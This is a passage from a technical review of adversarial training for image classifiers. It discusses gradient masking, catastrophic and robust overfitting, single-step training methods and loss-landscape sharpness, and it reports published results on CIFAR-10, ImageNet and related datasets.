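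A made-up example shows how the bending works. Suppose that the loss on a picture starts at 0.1, rises linearly to 4 as the attacker moves 3 pixel units in the FGSM direction, and then falls linearly back to 0.1 at the budget of 8 units. FGSM jumps straight to 8 units, where the loss is 0.1. PGD with steps of 2 units moves to 2 units and then to 4 units, where the loss is about 3.2. The correct class then has a probability of only 4%, so the network is wrong. Training on the FGSM example would not fix this weakness.

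### Evidence from ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues examined Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained with a single-step attack. This attack is a variant of FGSM that moves each picture towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. To measure how well it solved the inner maximization, Tramèr's group divided the loss it reached on 1,000 test pictures by the loss an iterative attack reached. The ratio averaged 19% on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. (They write that the attack gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but they treat the fall to 7% as a deterioration, so the figures must be shares of the highest loss found.) On Inception ResNet v2, the ratio fell from 17% to 8%.

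The attack was weak even though the average gradient was larger than the ordinary network's, at 0.17 against 0.10. A flat loss surface, which might be a sign of real robustness, would have made the gradient smaller. The gradient's direction had become less useful, as the cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

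The table gives the two networks' error rates at a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single-step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single-step, transferred from undefended networks | 42.1–43.8% | 35.2–36.3% |
| Two-step, white-box | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then single-step, white-box | 80.0% | 64.8% |

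The trained network appeared to lose very little accuracy under the white-box single-step attack. But examples computed against other networks fooled it more often than examples computed against itself. An attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so this is strong evidence of gradient masking. Some of the improvement was real, because transferred examples caused fewer errors than they did on the ordinary network, but it was much smaller than the improvement measured with the white-box attack.

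The last row of the table comes from an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed to get away from the distorted area around the picture. R+FGSM first takes a random step of size α and then spends the rest of the budget on one gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(gradient of the loss at x′)

In this test α was ε/2, and the gradient step again targeted the least likely class. The attack takes a random step and then a single gradient step, yet it caused more errors on the adversarially trained network than an attack with two gradient steps. On that network, a random direction was therefore a better first step than the gradient. On the ordinary network, the attack with two gradient steps was stronger, as expected.

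The examples computed against the trained network were also weak against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples computed against the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore made the attack itself worse, rather than just teaching the network to recognize typical single-step examples, which would still have fooled other networks.

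Training on R+FGSM did not solve the problem. On MNIST, a network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way had over 90% accuracy against R+FGSM but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Their remedy was to add adversarial examples from other, fixed networks to the training data, which a later section covers.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, argued that multi-step training can end in a degenerate minimum too. An MNIST network trained with PGD in the ℓ∞ norm seemed to withstand ℓ2 attacks as well, with 92.8% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD. An attack that averages gradients over random noise around the image reduced this to 0%. The same attack in the ℓ∞ norm left accuracy at 91.3%, so the network was robust to the perturbations it was trained against, and the failure was outside that training budget. The thresholds in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST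 network may explain both results, since gradients vanish below them but an ℓ2 attacker can change a few pixels enough to cross them. Li and colleagues did not find the effect on CIFAR-10.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can train normally with FGSM for several epochs (passes through the training set) and then lose its robustness to PGD almost at once. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this collapse in *Fast is better than free* (2020), and researchers now call it catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting, which the next section covers, is a different, slower decline that also affects PGD training.

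The collapse does not show up in clean accuracy, and accuracy under FGSM even rises. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a standard 18-layer network, PreActResNet-18, with FGSM on several datasets. On CIFAR-10, it ended with 83.80% clean accuracy and 0.01% accuracy under ten-step PGD. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it correctly classified 36.61% of unaltered pictures but 88.21% of FGSM examples. Accuracy can rise under attack because FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to the picture, so a network can learn gradients that make this change reveal the label.

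The collapse happens quickly. In one CIFAR-10 run, the gradients around the training pictures began to lose their alignment at about batch 3,775, and about 50 weight updates later, accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Most single-step methods can't recover after the collapse, because their attack no longer produces the examples that would correct the network.

Teymourian and colleagues also tested collapsed networks with FGSM perturbations of different sizes. The table compares two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, one using FGSM and the other using ten-step PGD.

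| Size of the FGSM change in testing | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained with FGSM | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% | 41.18% |
| Accuracy, trained with PGD | 70.87% | 64.14% | 50.86% | 40.66% | 31.47% |

The PGD-trained network does worse as the change grows, but the FGSM-trained network does far worse at 3/255 than at 5/255. Moving further in the same direction therefore brings the picture back to the correct class, as in the made-up example above. PGD finds the harmful region in between and reduces the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to less than 0.2% at every size in the table. Teymourian and colleagues call this pattern epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training attacks that always take a step of the same size.

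A network that resists FGSM without becoming robust to other attacks must have a strongly curved loss surface. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the FGSM point would have the highest loss in the permitted region, and the network could lower that loss only by becoming more robust. This failure therefore requires the gradient to reverse somewhere between the picture and the FGSM point. Most remedies either keep the loss surface close to linear or vary the attack so that lowering the loss at a single point is not enough.

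### Random starts, gradient alignment and noise

Wong and colleagues proposed FGSM-RS, which starts at a random point in the permitted region, takes one step of 1.25ε, and clips the result to the budget. R+FGSM with α = ε/2 either changes a pixel value by the full ε or leaves it unchanged, while FGSM-RS can also produce changes in between. As a safeguard, they measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images during training and stopped when it dropped sharply.

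The random start makes collapse less likely but doesn't prevent it. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS reached 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack with PreActResNet-18. With the closely related ResNet-18, accuracy averaged 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20 points, so some runs collapsed and others did not. With a wider network, accuracy was 0%.

Stopping training at the right moment preserves much of the robustness that would otherwise be lost. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks with more than twenty methods and kept the checkpoint of each that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. Even plain FGSM training then reached 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. They also averaged the weights over training and softened the labels, so early stopping may not explain the whole result.

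Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), acted on the curvature directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(gradient at x, gradient at x + η))

Here η is a random change within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On a linear surface, the two gradients are the same and the penalty is zero. When the gradients point in unrelated directions, the cosine is near zero and the penalty is close to λ. The penalty takes a lot of computing time because training has to differentiate through gradients. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds, not far below the 6,954 seconds PGD training took, and reached 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack.

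N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in *Make Some Noise* (2022), does almost as well, with 47.77% in 1,941 seconds. It adds random noise of up to twice the budget, takes one gradient step equal to the budget, and does not clip the result. With a budget of 8, a pixel value can end anywhere from 8 units against the gradient direction to 24 units along it. The network therefore trains on perturbations of many different sizes, some well beyond the budget.

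### SORA and the quadratic upper bound

SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' method, chooses the step size from the curvature. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is a parabola and the slope has halved after a step of size α. It will reach zero after a step of 2α, which is where the loss is highest. In general, if r is the slope after the step divided by the slope before it, the best step size is

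α* = α / (1 − r)

Both slopes come from gradients that single-step training computes anyway, one for the attack and one for the weight update. SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, caps the result at twice the budget, and uses a running average of r from earlier batches. For each pixel value, it then draws a separate step between 0 and α*. With a budget of 8/255, the rule shortens the steps only when r falls below about 0.68.

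On CIFAR-10 that rarely happened, and SORA used the maximum in all but a few early batches. This left a random start with random step sizes, much like N-FGSM, and the two methods scored nearly the same under AutoAttack, 43.83% for SORA and 43.95% for N-FGSM. The adjustment mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, where SORA scored 35.54% and N-FGSM 1.90%. Halving N-FGSM's step size largely fixed the problem there, giving 37.08% under ten-step PGD, but it lowered the PGD score on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. SORA needed no such tuning, though training with ten-step PGD reached 50.70% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, 15 points more than SORA.

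You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, left the attack alone and changed the loss. Let z be the network's scores on the unaltered picture, z′ its scores on the altered one, p the probabilities it assigns to the classes on the unaltered picture, and y a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The new loss is

L(z) + (z′ − z) · (p − y) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

The first two terms are a straight-line estimate of the loss on the altered picture. Cross-entropy curves upwards as a function of the scores, but its curvature is bounded, and the third term is large enough that the sum never falls below the true loss.

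The third term also penalizes changes that seem to help. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.95 and a distorted gradient leads the attack to raise that class's score by 4. The ordinary loss falls to about 0.001, which rewards the distortion. The new loss is 0.05 − 0.2 + 4, or about 3.85, so training pushes the scores on the two pictures closer together.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this raised N-FGSM from 45.17% to 47.00% under AutoAttack and ten-step PGD training from 48.33% to 49.91%. But FGSM-RS fell from 43.34% to 38.48%, and its clean accuracy fell by 13 points. You and Lee think that FGSM-RS produces misleading examples and that the new loss smooths the surface around the wrong points. This is possible because the formula bounds the loss only at the δ the attack found, not at the worst δ in the permitted region.

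### The best single-step results against PGD

For each of the three sets of experiments, the table compares the best single-step method with multi-step PGD training on the same network. All results are on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. N-FGSM scored 43.95%, 45.17% and 47.77% in the three sets. Scores are comparable only within each set, because the sets differ in their training schedules and other settings.

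| Experiments | Best single-step method | Score | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teymourian and colleagues, PreActResNet-18 | NuAT | 45.90% | 46.15% |
| You and Lee, ResNet-18 | FGSM-PGI with the quadratic bound | 48.58% | 48.33% |
| Pan and Yao, ResNet-18 | NuAT | 50.10% | 50.49% |

NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on unaltered and attacked pictures across a whole batch. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from the change it found for the same picture in an earlier epoch, which spreads a multi-step search over several epochs. Its entry in the table uses a version of You and Lee's loss that gradually returns to the ordinary one. You and Lee's bound also helps PGD training, putting it ahead again at 49.91%.

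Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Many do match or surpass their plain PGD entry, at 44.33%, but the single-step methods in this comparison used weight averaging, so they should be compared with PGD with weight averaging, which scored 50.49% in the table. NuAT came within 0.4 points of that score with 2,937 seconds of training instead of 7,027.

These near-ties come from the best of about ten or more methods, and the winner is not always reliable. NuAT fell to an average of 18.60% when Teymourian and colleagues switched from PreActResNet-18 to ResNet-18. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-100, NuAT reached only 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for PGD with weight averaging. LIET, another single-step method, was more consistent. It stayed within about half a point of PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and was 0.1 points ahead on Tiny ImageNet.

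### How much more attack steps help

Teymourian and colleagues trained the same network with attacks of different strengths, which shows how much robustness each improvement in the attack adds. The robust accuracies below were again measured with AutoAttack.

| Training attack | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 robust | PathMNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.94% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.47% |
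| FGSM | 83.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.42% |
| N-FGSM | 79.05% | 43.95% | 21.75% | 1.90% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.78% | 42.30% | 20.72% | 40.84% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.37% | 46.15% | 22.88% | 50.70% |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the gain comes from replacing an attack that collapses with one that doesn't. Going from two PGD steps to ten raises robust accuracy by only 3.9 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.4. The eight extra steps add 2.2 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 but almost 10 on PathMNIST, so how many steps are enough depends on the data.

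The comparison ends at ten steps, but attacks on trained networks suggest that training with more steps would add little on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao's network, trained by PGD with weight averaging, kept 55.05% accuracy against ten steps of PGD, 54.17% against fifty steps, and 50.49% against AutoAttack. Switching from fifty-step PGD to AutoAttack thus lowered accuracy about four times as much as adding forty steps did. Training against a more varied attack might therefore gain a few points.

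Even so, the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% is more than 27 points above the ten-step result in the table, far more than any of these changes to the attack could add. Pan and Yao's two PGD entries suggest another cause. Weight averaging doesn't change the attack, but the entry that used it scored 6.2 points higher than the one that didn't, a larger difference than eight extra attack steps made on CIFAR-10.

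## Why robust test accuracy peaks and then falls during training

During PGD training, a network's robust test accuracy usually peaks well before the end and then falls. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) called this decline robust overfitting. In ordinary training, an image classifier that already fits every training image usually maintains or even improves its test accuracy as training continues.

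In its main CIFAR-10 run, "Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" repeated Mądry and colleagues' experiment with a wide network. The run lasted 200 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop. It then declined to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs, while the loss on adversarially perturbed training images kept falling. Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same period, so neither it nor the training loss showed the decline in robustness.

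The table gives accuracy at the most robust checkpoint and at the end of training, with all perturbation budgets measured in the ℓ∞ norm. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust, best | Robust, end | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
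| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The ImageNet row is the least reliable. Rice and colleagues produced it by continuing to train a robust network that others had published, and its final robust accuracy varied by about 9 points between epochs. Clean accuracy also fell sharply, which did not happen on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, robust accuracy fell only 2.7 points from its peak.

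The drop in the learning rate is only part of the cause. On SVHN, where training started with a lower rate, the decline began before any drop. On CIFAR-10, lowering the rate gradually produced smoother curves but still led to overfitting, and the best checkpoints were worse than the best one after an abrupt drop. Wider networks were more robust both at their peak and at the end of training, but robust accuracy still fell between those points at every width.

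Robust overfitting appears only on unseen images, and it appears under the same attack that training uses. The sudden collapse in single-step training is different because a stronger attack reveals it even on the training images. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM steps small enough to avoid this collapse, robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

### Early stopping and its rivals

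The simplest remedy is to set aside some training images, measure robust accuracy on them after each epoch, and keep the best checkpoint. Using 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, Rice and colleagues selected a PreActResNet-18 checkpoint with 53.1% robust test accuracy. Selecting the checkpoint on the test set, which is not a fair evaluation, gave 53.3%.

They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the same network, using the best setting they found for each. These were ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, which discourage large weights; cutout, which hides a square patch of each image; and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

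| Remedy | Robust, best | Robust, end |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra pictures with machine-made labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

When training ran to the end, none of these methods beat the 53.1% robust accuracy from early stopping. Penalties strong enough to remove the decline also kept the network from fitting the data well. The network trained with extra images didn't decline steadily, but its robust accuracy swung by several points from epoch to epoch, which lowered its final average.

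Early stopping also changes how to read the progress that researchers had reported since 2018. TRADES, the best-known successor to PGD training, minimizes

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the class probabilities on the attacked picture differ from those on the unaltered one, and β sets its weight. In its original paper, this method reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement over PGD training. With the same network design and 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from the best checkpoint of plain PGD training.

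The published TRADES code stopped training at epoch 76, one epoch after the learning rate dropped, when robust accuracy was near its peak. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Much of its apparent advantage therefore came from comparing a network near its peak with one trained well past it.

### Hard pictures and overconfident labels

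Early stopping avoids the decline but doesn't explain it. One family of explanations concerns the labels. Training normally uses one-hot labels, which assign probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other, so the loss keeps decreasing as the network approaches certainty. But if a picture lies close to the boundary between cat and dog, it may be unreasonable to be certain about every permitted perturbation of it. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) proposed that the network eventually fits the labels of such pictures by memorizing them one by one, which makes it less robust on new pictures.

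Networks are certainly large enough to do so. With TRADES, a wide network learned random labels for nearly all attacked CIFAR-10 training pictures, although no general rule connects such labels to the pictures. (PGD training on random labels failed to converge until the researchers mixed in the loss on unaltered pictures at the start.)

They offered two pieces of evidence for the link to the decline. First, robust overfitting did not occur with small perturbation budgets, where it is more reasonable to demand certainty. Second, two networks trained from different random starts largely agreed on which training images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Neither result is decisive, because most rival explanations also predict less overfitting at small budgets, and the agreement shows that difficulty comes from the images but not that difficult images cause the decline.

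Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) tested this more directly in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* by deleting training pictures. They ranked each picture by the share of epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack. When they deleted the lowest-ranked pictures, about 30% of CIFAR-10, and trained with PGD from scratch, robust test accuracy no longer declined. With TRADES, they had to delete about 50%. Deleting the same number of pictures at random did not prevent the decline, so the smaller training set does not explain the result.

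The deleted pictures contributed little even before the decline. Deleting up to 40% of the pictures by rank lowered the best accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point, while deleting pictures at random lowered it quickly. Many of the lowest-ranked pictures look ambiguous, and people struggle to identify them after an attack, but the researchers found they were not simply mislabelled.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), by the same three researchers, argued that the attack itself makes labels wrong. Suppose 80% of people would call a blurred picture a cat and 20% a dog, and an attack shifts this to 60% and 40%. Training still labels the picture 100% cat. The researchers attributed most of the overfitting to this mismatch, and they greatly reduced the overfitting by replacing the labels with corrected versions of the network's own probabilities. They also described the decline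 in robust test accuracy as the early part of a double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again if training goes on long enough.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives separate evidence that fitting wrong labels damages robustness more than clean accuracy. As the share of randomized training labels grew, error under PGD rose sharply, while error on clean test images rose much more slowly. This resembles the pattern in Rice and colleagues' table, but here the wrong labels were in the dataset before any attack.

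### Small losses, shared features and the attacker's objective

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which pictures cause the decline. They trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and excluded attacked pictures from the weight updates based on their loss. Excluding pictures with small losses ended the decline, but excluding those with large losses at about epoch 100, just before the decline would begin, did not. They attribute the decline to continued training on pictures that the attack barely affects once the network has become more robust.

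Two further methods keep every picture in training but try to stop the network from fitting it too closely. The first scales any loss below 1.5 up to 1.5. It seemed to work very well under 20-step PGD, with robust accuracy of 56.90% at the peak and 56.87% at the end. But under AutoAttack the same network reached only 26.93%, far below the 42.08% of ordinary PGD training, so most of the gain was an illusion of the kind that score scaling produces. The second method perturbs the weights in a direction that raises the small losses. Its robust accuracy barely fell under AutoAttack, from 50.70% at the peak to 50.32% at the end. But weight perturbation also favours flat minima, so this success doesn't show that small losses caused the fall in robust accuracy.

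Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, looked instead at which features the network uses to classify images. Wheels, for instance, help separate a car from a cat, but because trucks have them too, they also raise the score for "truck", which the loss penalizes when labels are one-hot. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only cars have, and an attacker then needs to disrupt fewer features.

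To measure this, Wei and colleagues split each class score into the contributions of individual features in the last layer. They averaged these contributions over attacked test images of each class, compared the averages for every pair of classes, and added up the positive similarities. The total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 when robust accuracy peaked, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Robust accuracy at those points was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%.

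They also analysed a linear classifier with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each other class. Above a certain perturbation budget, adversarial training gives the shared features zero weight, even though putting some weight on them would always make a correct answer under attack more likely. In real networks the evidence is only a correlation, so the loss of shared features might lower robustness, or memorization might cause both.

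A last explanation is the mismatch, described earlier, between the cross-entropy loss that PGD raises and the errors that an attacker wants. Robey, Latorre, Cevher and their colleagues proved that, because of this mismatch, standard adversarial training gives no guarantee about the error rate. In their version, the defender still minimizes cross-entropy, but the attacker maximizes the lead of a wrong class over the correct one. They call this a non-zero-sum game because the two sides no longer optimize the same quantity. Their method matched the robustness of standard adversarial training and, they report, avoided robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the algorithm BETA and describes its robustness on CIFAR-10 as competitive.

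The mismatch alone doesn't explain why robustness keeps improving on training images while declining on test images, since the same flawed attack applies to both. BETA may avoid the decline for another reason. Its attack might, for example, make the training images harder to memorize.

### Soft labels and robust teachers

If certainty is the problem, less certain labels should help. Dong, Xu and colleagues used temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average, p, of the network's outputs for each training picture. After each epoch, p becomes 0.9p plus 0.1 times the new output. The training loss adds a penalty of up to 30 times the squared distance between p, rescaled to sum to 1, and the output on the attacked picture. If the outputs for a picture have stayed uncertain for a hundred epochs, their average is uncertain too, so the penalty grows if the network suddenly becomes certain about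 that picture.

The researchers compared this with other methods on a ResNet-18. Label smoothing moves the same small amount of probability to the wrong classes for every picture. Self-adaptive training blends the network's own predictions into the labels. Co-teaching uses two networks, each of which selects the pictures with small loss for the other to train on and skips the rest. All figures are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

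| Method | Best | End | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with one-hot labels | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 |
| Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% | 0.48 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.59 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |

Uniform label smoothing removed only about a fifth of the decline in robust test accuracy, while the methods that treat images differently from one another removed most of it. This fits the view that some images need less certain labels than others. The distillation result is harder to interpret because weight averaging may account for part of it.

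In distillation, a student network learns to match the class probabilities of a teacher network. Adversarial distillation does this on adversarial examples, with a robust teacher. The most robust teacher often doesn't produce the most robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that success depended on how many of the student's adversarial examples also fooled the teacher, and improved results by weighting training pictures accordingly.

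A year later, in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) described poor transfer as a symptom and proposed a cause. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, with six training methods and ten random starts for each. At their peaks, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures under attack. With a much wider network, the number was 1,559. These pictures seem to require features that a small network can't represent. A large teacher can represent more of them, so it gives confident labels that the student has no sound way to match.

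Lee and Chung worked out the consequences in a two-layer student network. Some of its training pictures contain a feature it can learn, a few contain only a feature it can't, and the rest of each picture is random noise. The student soon learns the first feature, and the pictures containing it then produce almost no gradient, while the unlearnable pictures continue to produce a larger one. If the teacher labels the unlearnable pictures confidently, this gradient makes the student memorize their noise, and an attacker can then use the memorized pattern to override the real feature in new pictures. A teacher that is undecided on the unlearnable pictures prevents this memorization. One-hot labels have the same effect as a confident teacher, so the argument also applies to ordinary PGD training. The proof assumes that the student cannot learn the second feature at all, so it shows that the mechanism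 is possible but not how much of the decline it causes in real networks.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable pictures in a training set with unlearnable ones, keeping the size of the set fixed. The more they replaced, the lower robust test accuracy was, both with PGD training and with a confident teacher. With an uncertain teacher, the student remained robust and left many of the unlearnable pictures unfitted.

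They measured a teacher's uncertainty by its entropy on these pictures, which is 0 for complete certainty and about 2.3 for an even spread over ten classes. Across five distillation methods, students of a teacher with an entropy of 0.059 averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training, after a decline of 7.23 points. Students of a teacher with an entropy of 1.882 averaged 50.59%, after a decline of 0.53 points. The two teachers also differ in other ways, but across many public robust networks used as teachers, the student's robustness likewise rose with the teacher's entropy on hard pictures, and it fell with the teacher's own robust accuracy.

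### Where the explanations conflict

Studies disagree most sharply about which images to remove. If hard images cause the decline in robust test accuracy, removing them should end it, and Dong, Liu and Shang found that it did. Co-teaching, which also skips images with large losses, had a decline of only 1.11 points. But when Yu and colleagues removed large-loss images, the decline remained. They explicitly disagree with Dong, Xu and colleagues on this point.

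Differences in method may account for some of this. Yu and colleagues selected pictures by their loss and removed the hard ones only after about 100 epochs, when the network had already trained on them many times. Dong, Liu and Shang judged each picture over a whole run and removed it from the start. Also, a picture with a small loss isn't necessarily easy. The loss threshold of 1.5 in Yu and colleagues' remedy corresponds to a probability of only 22% for the correct class, so most pictures that the network classifies correctly fall below it. Yu and colleagues also found that the decline came mainly from pictures whose losses became small only after the learning rate dropped. A hard picture that the network has just memorized would fit this description. Leaving out small-loss pictures could therefore work by preventing memorization, which would make the two accounts largely compatible.

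In Yu and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell about as much for a wide network (6.04 points) as for a PreActResNet-18 (5.91 points). If hard pictures cause the decline, one might expect a smaller decline for the wide network, because Lee and Chung's unlearnable set is less than a third as large for a wide network of that size as for a ResNet-18. Perhaps a few unlearnable pictures are enough to cause the decline, or the wide network memorizes them more thoroughly.

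Testing very large perturbation budgets could in principle distinguish the two explanations. If larger attacks make labels less appropriate, the decline in robust accuracy should keep growing with the budget. Wei and colleagues instead predict that the decline shrinks at very large budgets, because the network never learns many shared features. They measured declines of 5.3, 4.6 and 3.2 percentage points at budgets of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. But peak accuracy also fell, from 47.8% to 31.3%, and each decline was between 10% and 12% of its peak, so the result does not clearly support either explanation.

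The non-zero-sum account makes the most distinctive prediction, which is that changing the attack objective should end the decline even if the images and one-hot labels stay the same. The reported results for BETA are consistent with this, whereas the label-based accounts would need an additional explanation for them.

No one seems to have run all these tests on the same network with the same training schedule. *Does Order Matter* (February 2026) still listed several explanations of robust overfitting without choosing between them. The best-supported explanation so far is that late training pushes the network to make confident predictions on images that don't justify them. The experiments with deletion, replacement and softer labels all support this explanation, while Yu and colleagues' large-loss experiment is the main evidence against it.

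### The gap that early stopping leaves

The late decline in robust test accuracy is different from the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Early stopping avoids the decline, but a large gap remains.

A model can have a large gap between its robust accuracy on training and test images even when its test accuracy barely falls from its peak. One of Lee and Chung's student models learned from the uncertain teacher through ARD, a standard distillation method. Its robust test accuracy ended only 0.40 points below its peak, so stopping early would have gained almost nothing. Yet at the end of training, its robust accuracy was still 22.26 points higher on training images than on test images. The gap may have been somewhat smaller at the peak, since training accuracy usually keeps rising. With the confident teacher, the same method gave a decline of 8.04 points and a gap of 53.38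 points.

Most of the remedies in this section mainly prevent the decline, raising the peak by about 3 points at most. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, only adding 500,000 images raised the peak much further, from 53.3% to 59.8%. The remaining gap therefore seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on when training stops.

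## Flat and sharp minima of the adversarial training loss

Two settings of a network's weights can have the same robust training loss but differ in how well they classify new pictures under attack. Some researchers have therefore tried to steer training towards a better final setting instead of only stopping it earlier. A local minimum of a loss is a setting of the weights where no small change lowers that loss. In adversarial training, the loss is R(θ), the worst-case loss at weights θ averaged over the training pictures.

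Weights that minimize another loss, such as the loss on FGSM examples, do not necessarily minimize R. A minimum of R is flat if R rises little when the weights change slightly, and sharp if R rises steeply.

The usual argument for flat minima is that training and test images give similar loss surfaces, as if one were a slightly shifted copy of the other. For the same weights, a small shift raises the loss much more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

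### Why the surface is less smooth

In adversarial training, a tiny weight update can change which of several roughly equally harmful perturbations δ is the worst, and this makes the gradient jump. Ordinary training avoids these jumps because its images stay fixed while the weights change.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with one weight, θ, and one input, x = 1. The loss is log(1 + e^(θx)), so training should make θ negative. The attacker moves x to 1 + ε when θ is positive and to 1 − ε when it is negative, so at θ = 0 the slope of the worst-case loss is (1 + ε)/2 on the right and (1 − ε)/2 on the left.

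With ε = 0.6, the slopes are 0.8 and 0.2, so the loss has a kink, but lowering θ still lowers it. With ε = 1.2, the slopes are 1.1 and −0.1, so the loss rises in both directions and the minimum is at θ = 0, where the classifier ignores its input. Liu and colleagues proved that the same happens to any linear classifier once the budget is large enough.

For networks, they assumed that the gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most L_θθ per unit of change in the weights and at most L_θx per unit of change in the picture. It follows that

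‖∇R(θ₁) − ∇R(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε L_θx

As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, but the second does not, so even a tiny update can change the gradient by an amount proportional to the budget. ReLU networks break the assumption even without an attack, but Liu and colleagues argue that the attack still makes their gradients change more abruptly.

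Theorists have connected this jump to robust overfitting. *PRBench* (2025) describes an analysis by Xiao and colleagues (2022) of losses that are smooth except for jumps of at most η. Their bound on the gap between training and test performance contains an extra term proportional to η. The true gap can be far below the bound, so the jumps are only a possible cause of robust overfitting.

### Larger budgets and a gradual start

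Liu and colleagues recorded the first and last 2,000 weight updates of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several budgets. At the start, larger budgets produced smaller gradients, the weights moved less, and robust training error fell more slowly. At the end, gradients were almost zero in ordinary training, but in adversarial training they were larger at larger budgets, so the weights were still fluctuating.

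They also measured the curvature of R around the final weights with the Hessian, the matrix of R's second derivatives. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The 20 largest eigenvalues all grew with the budget, even after the researchers divided them by the typical size of the loss.

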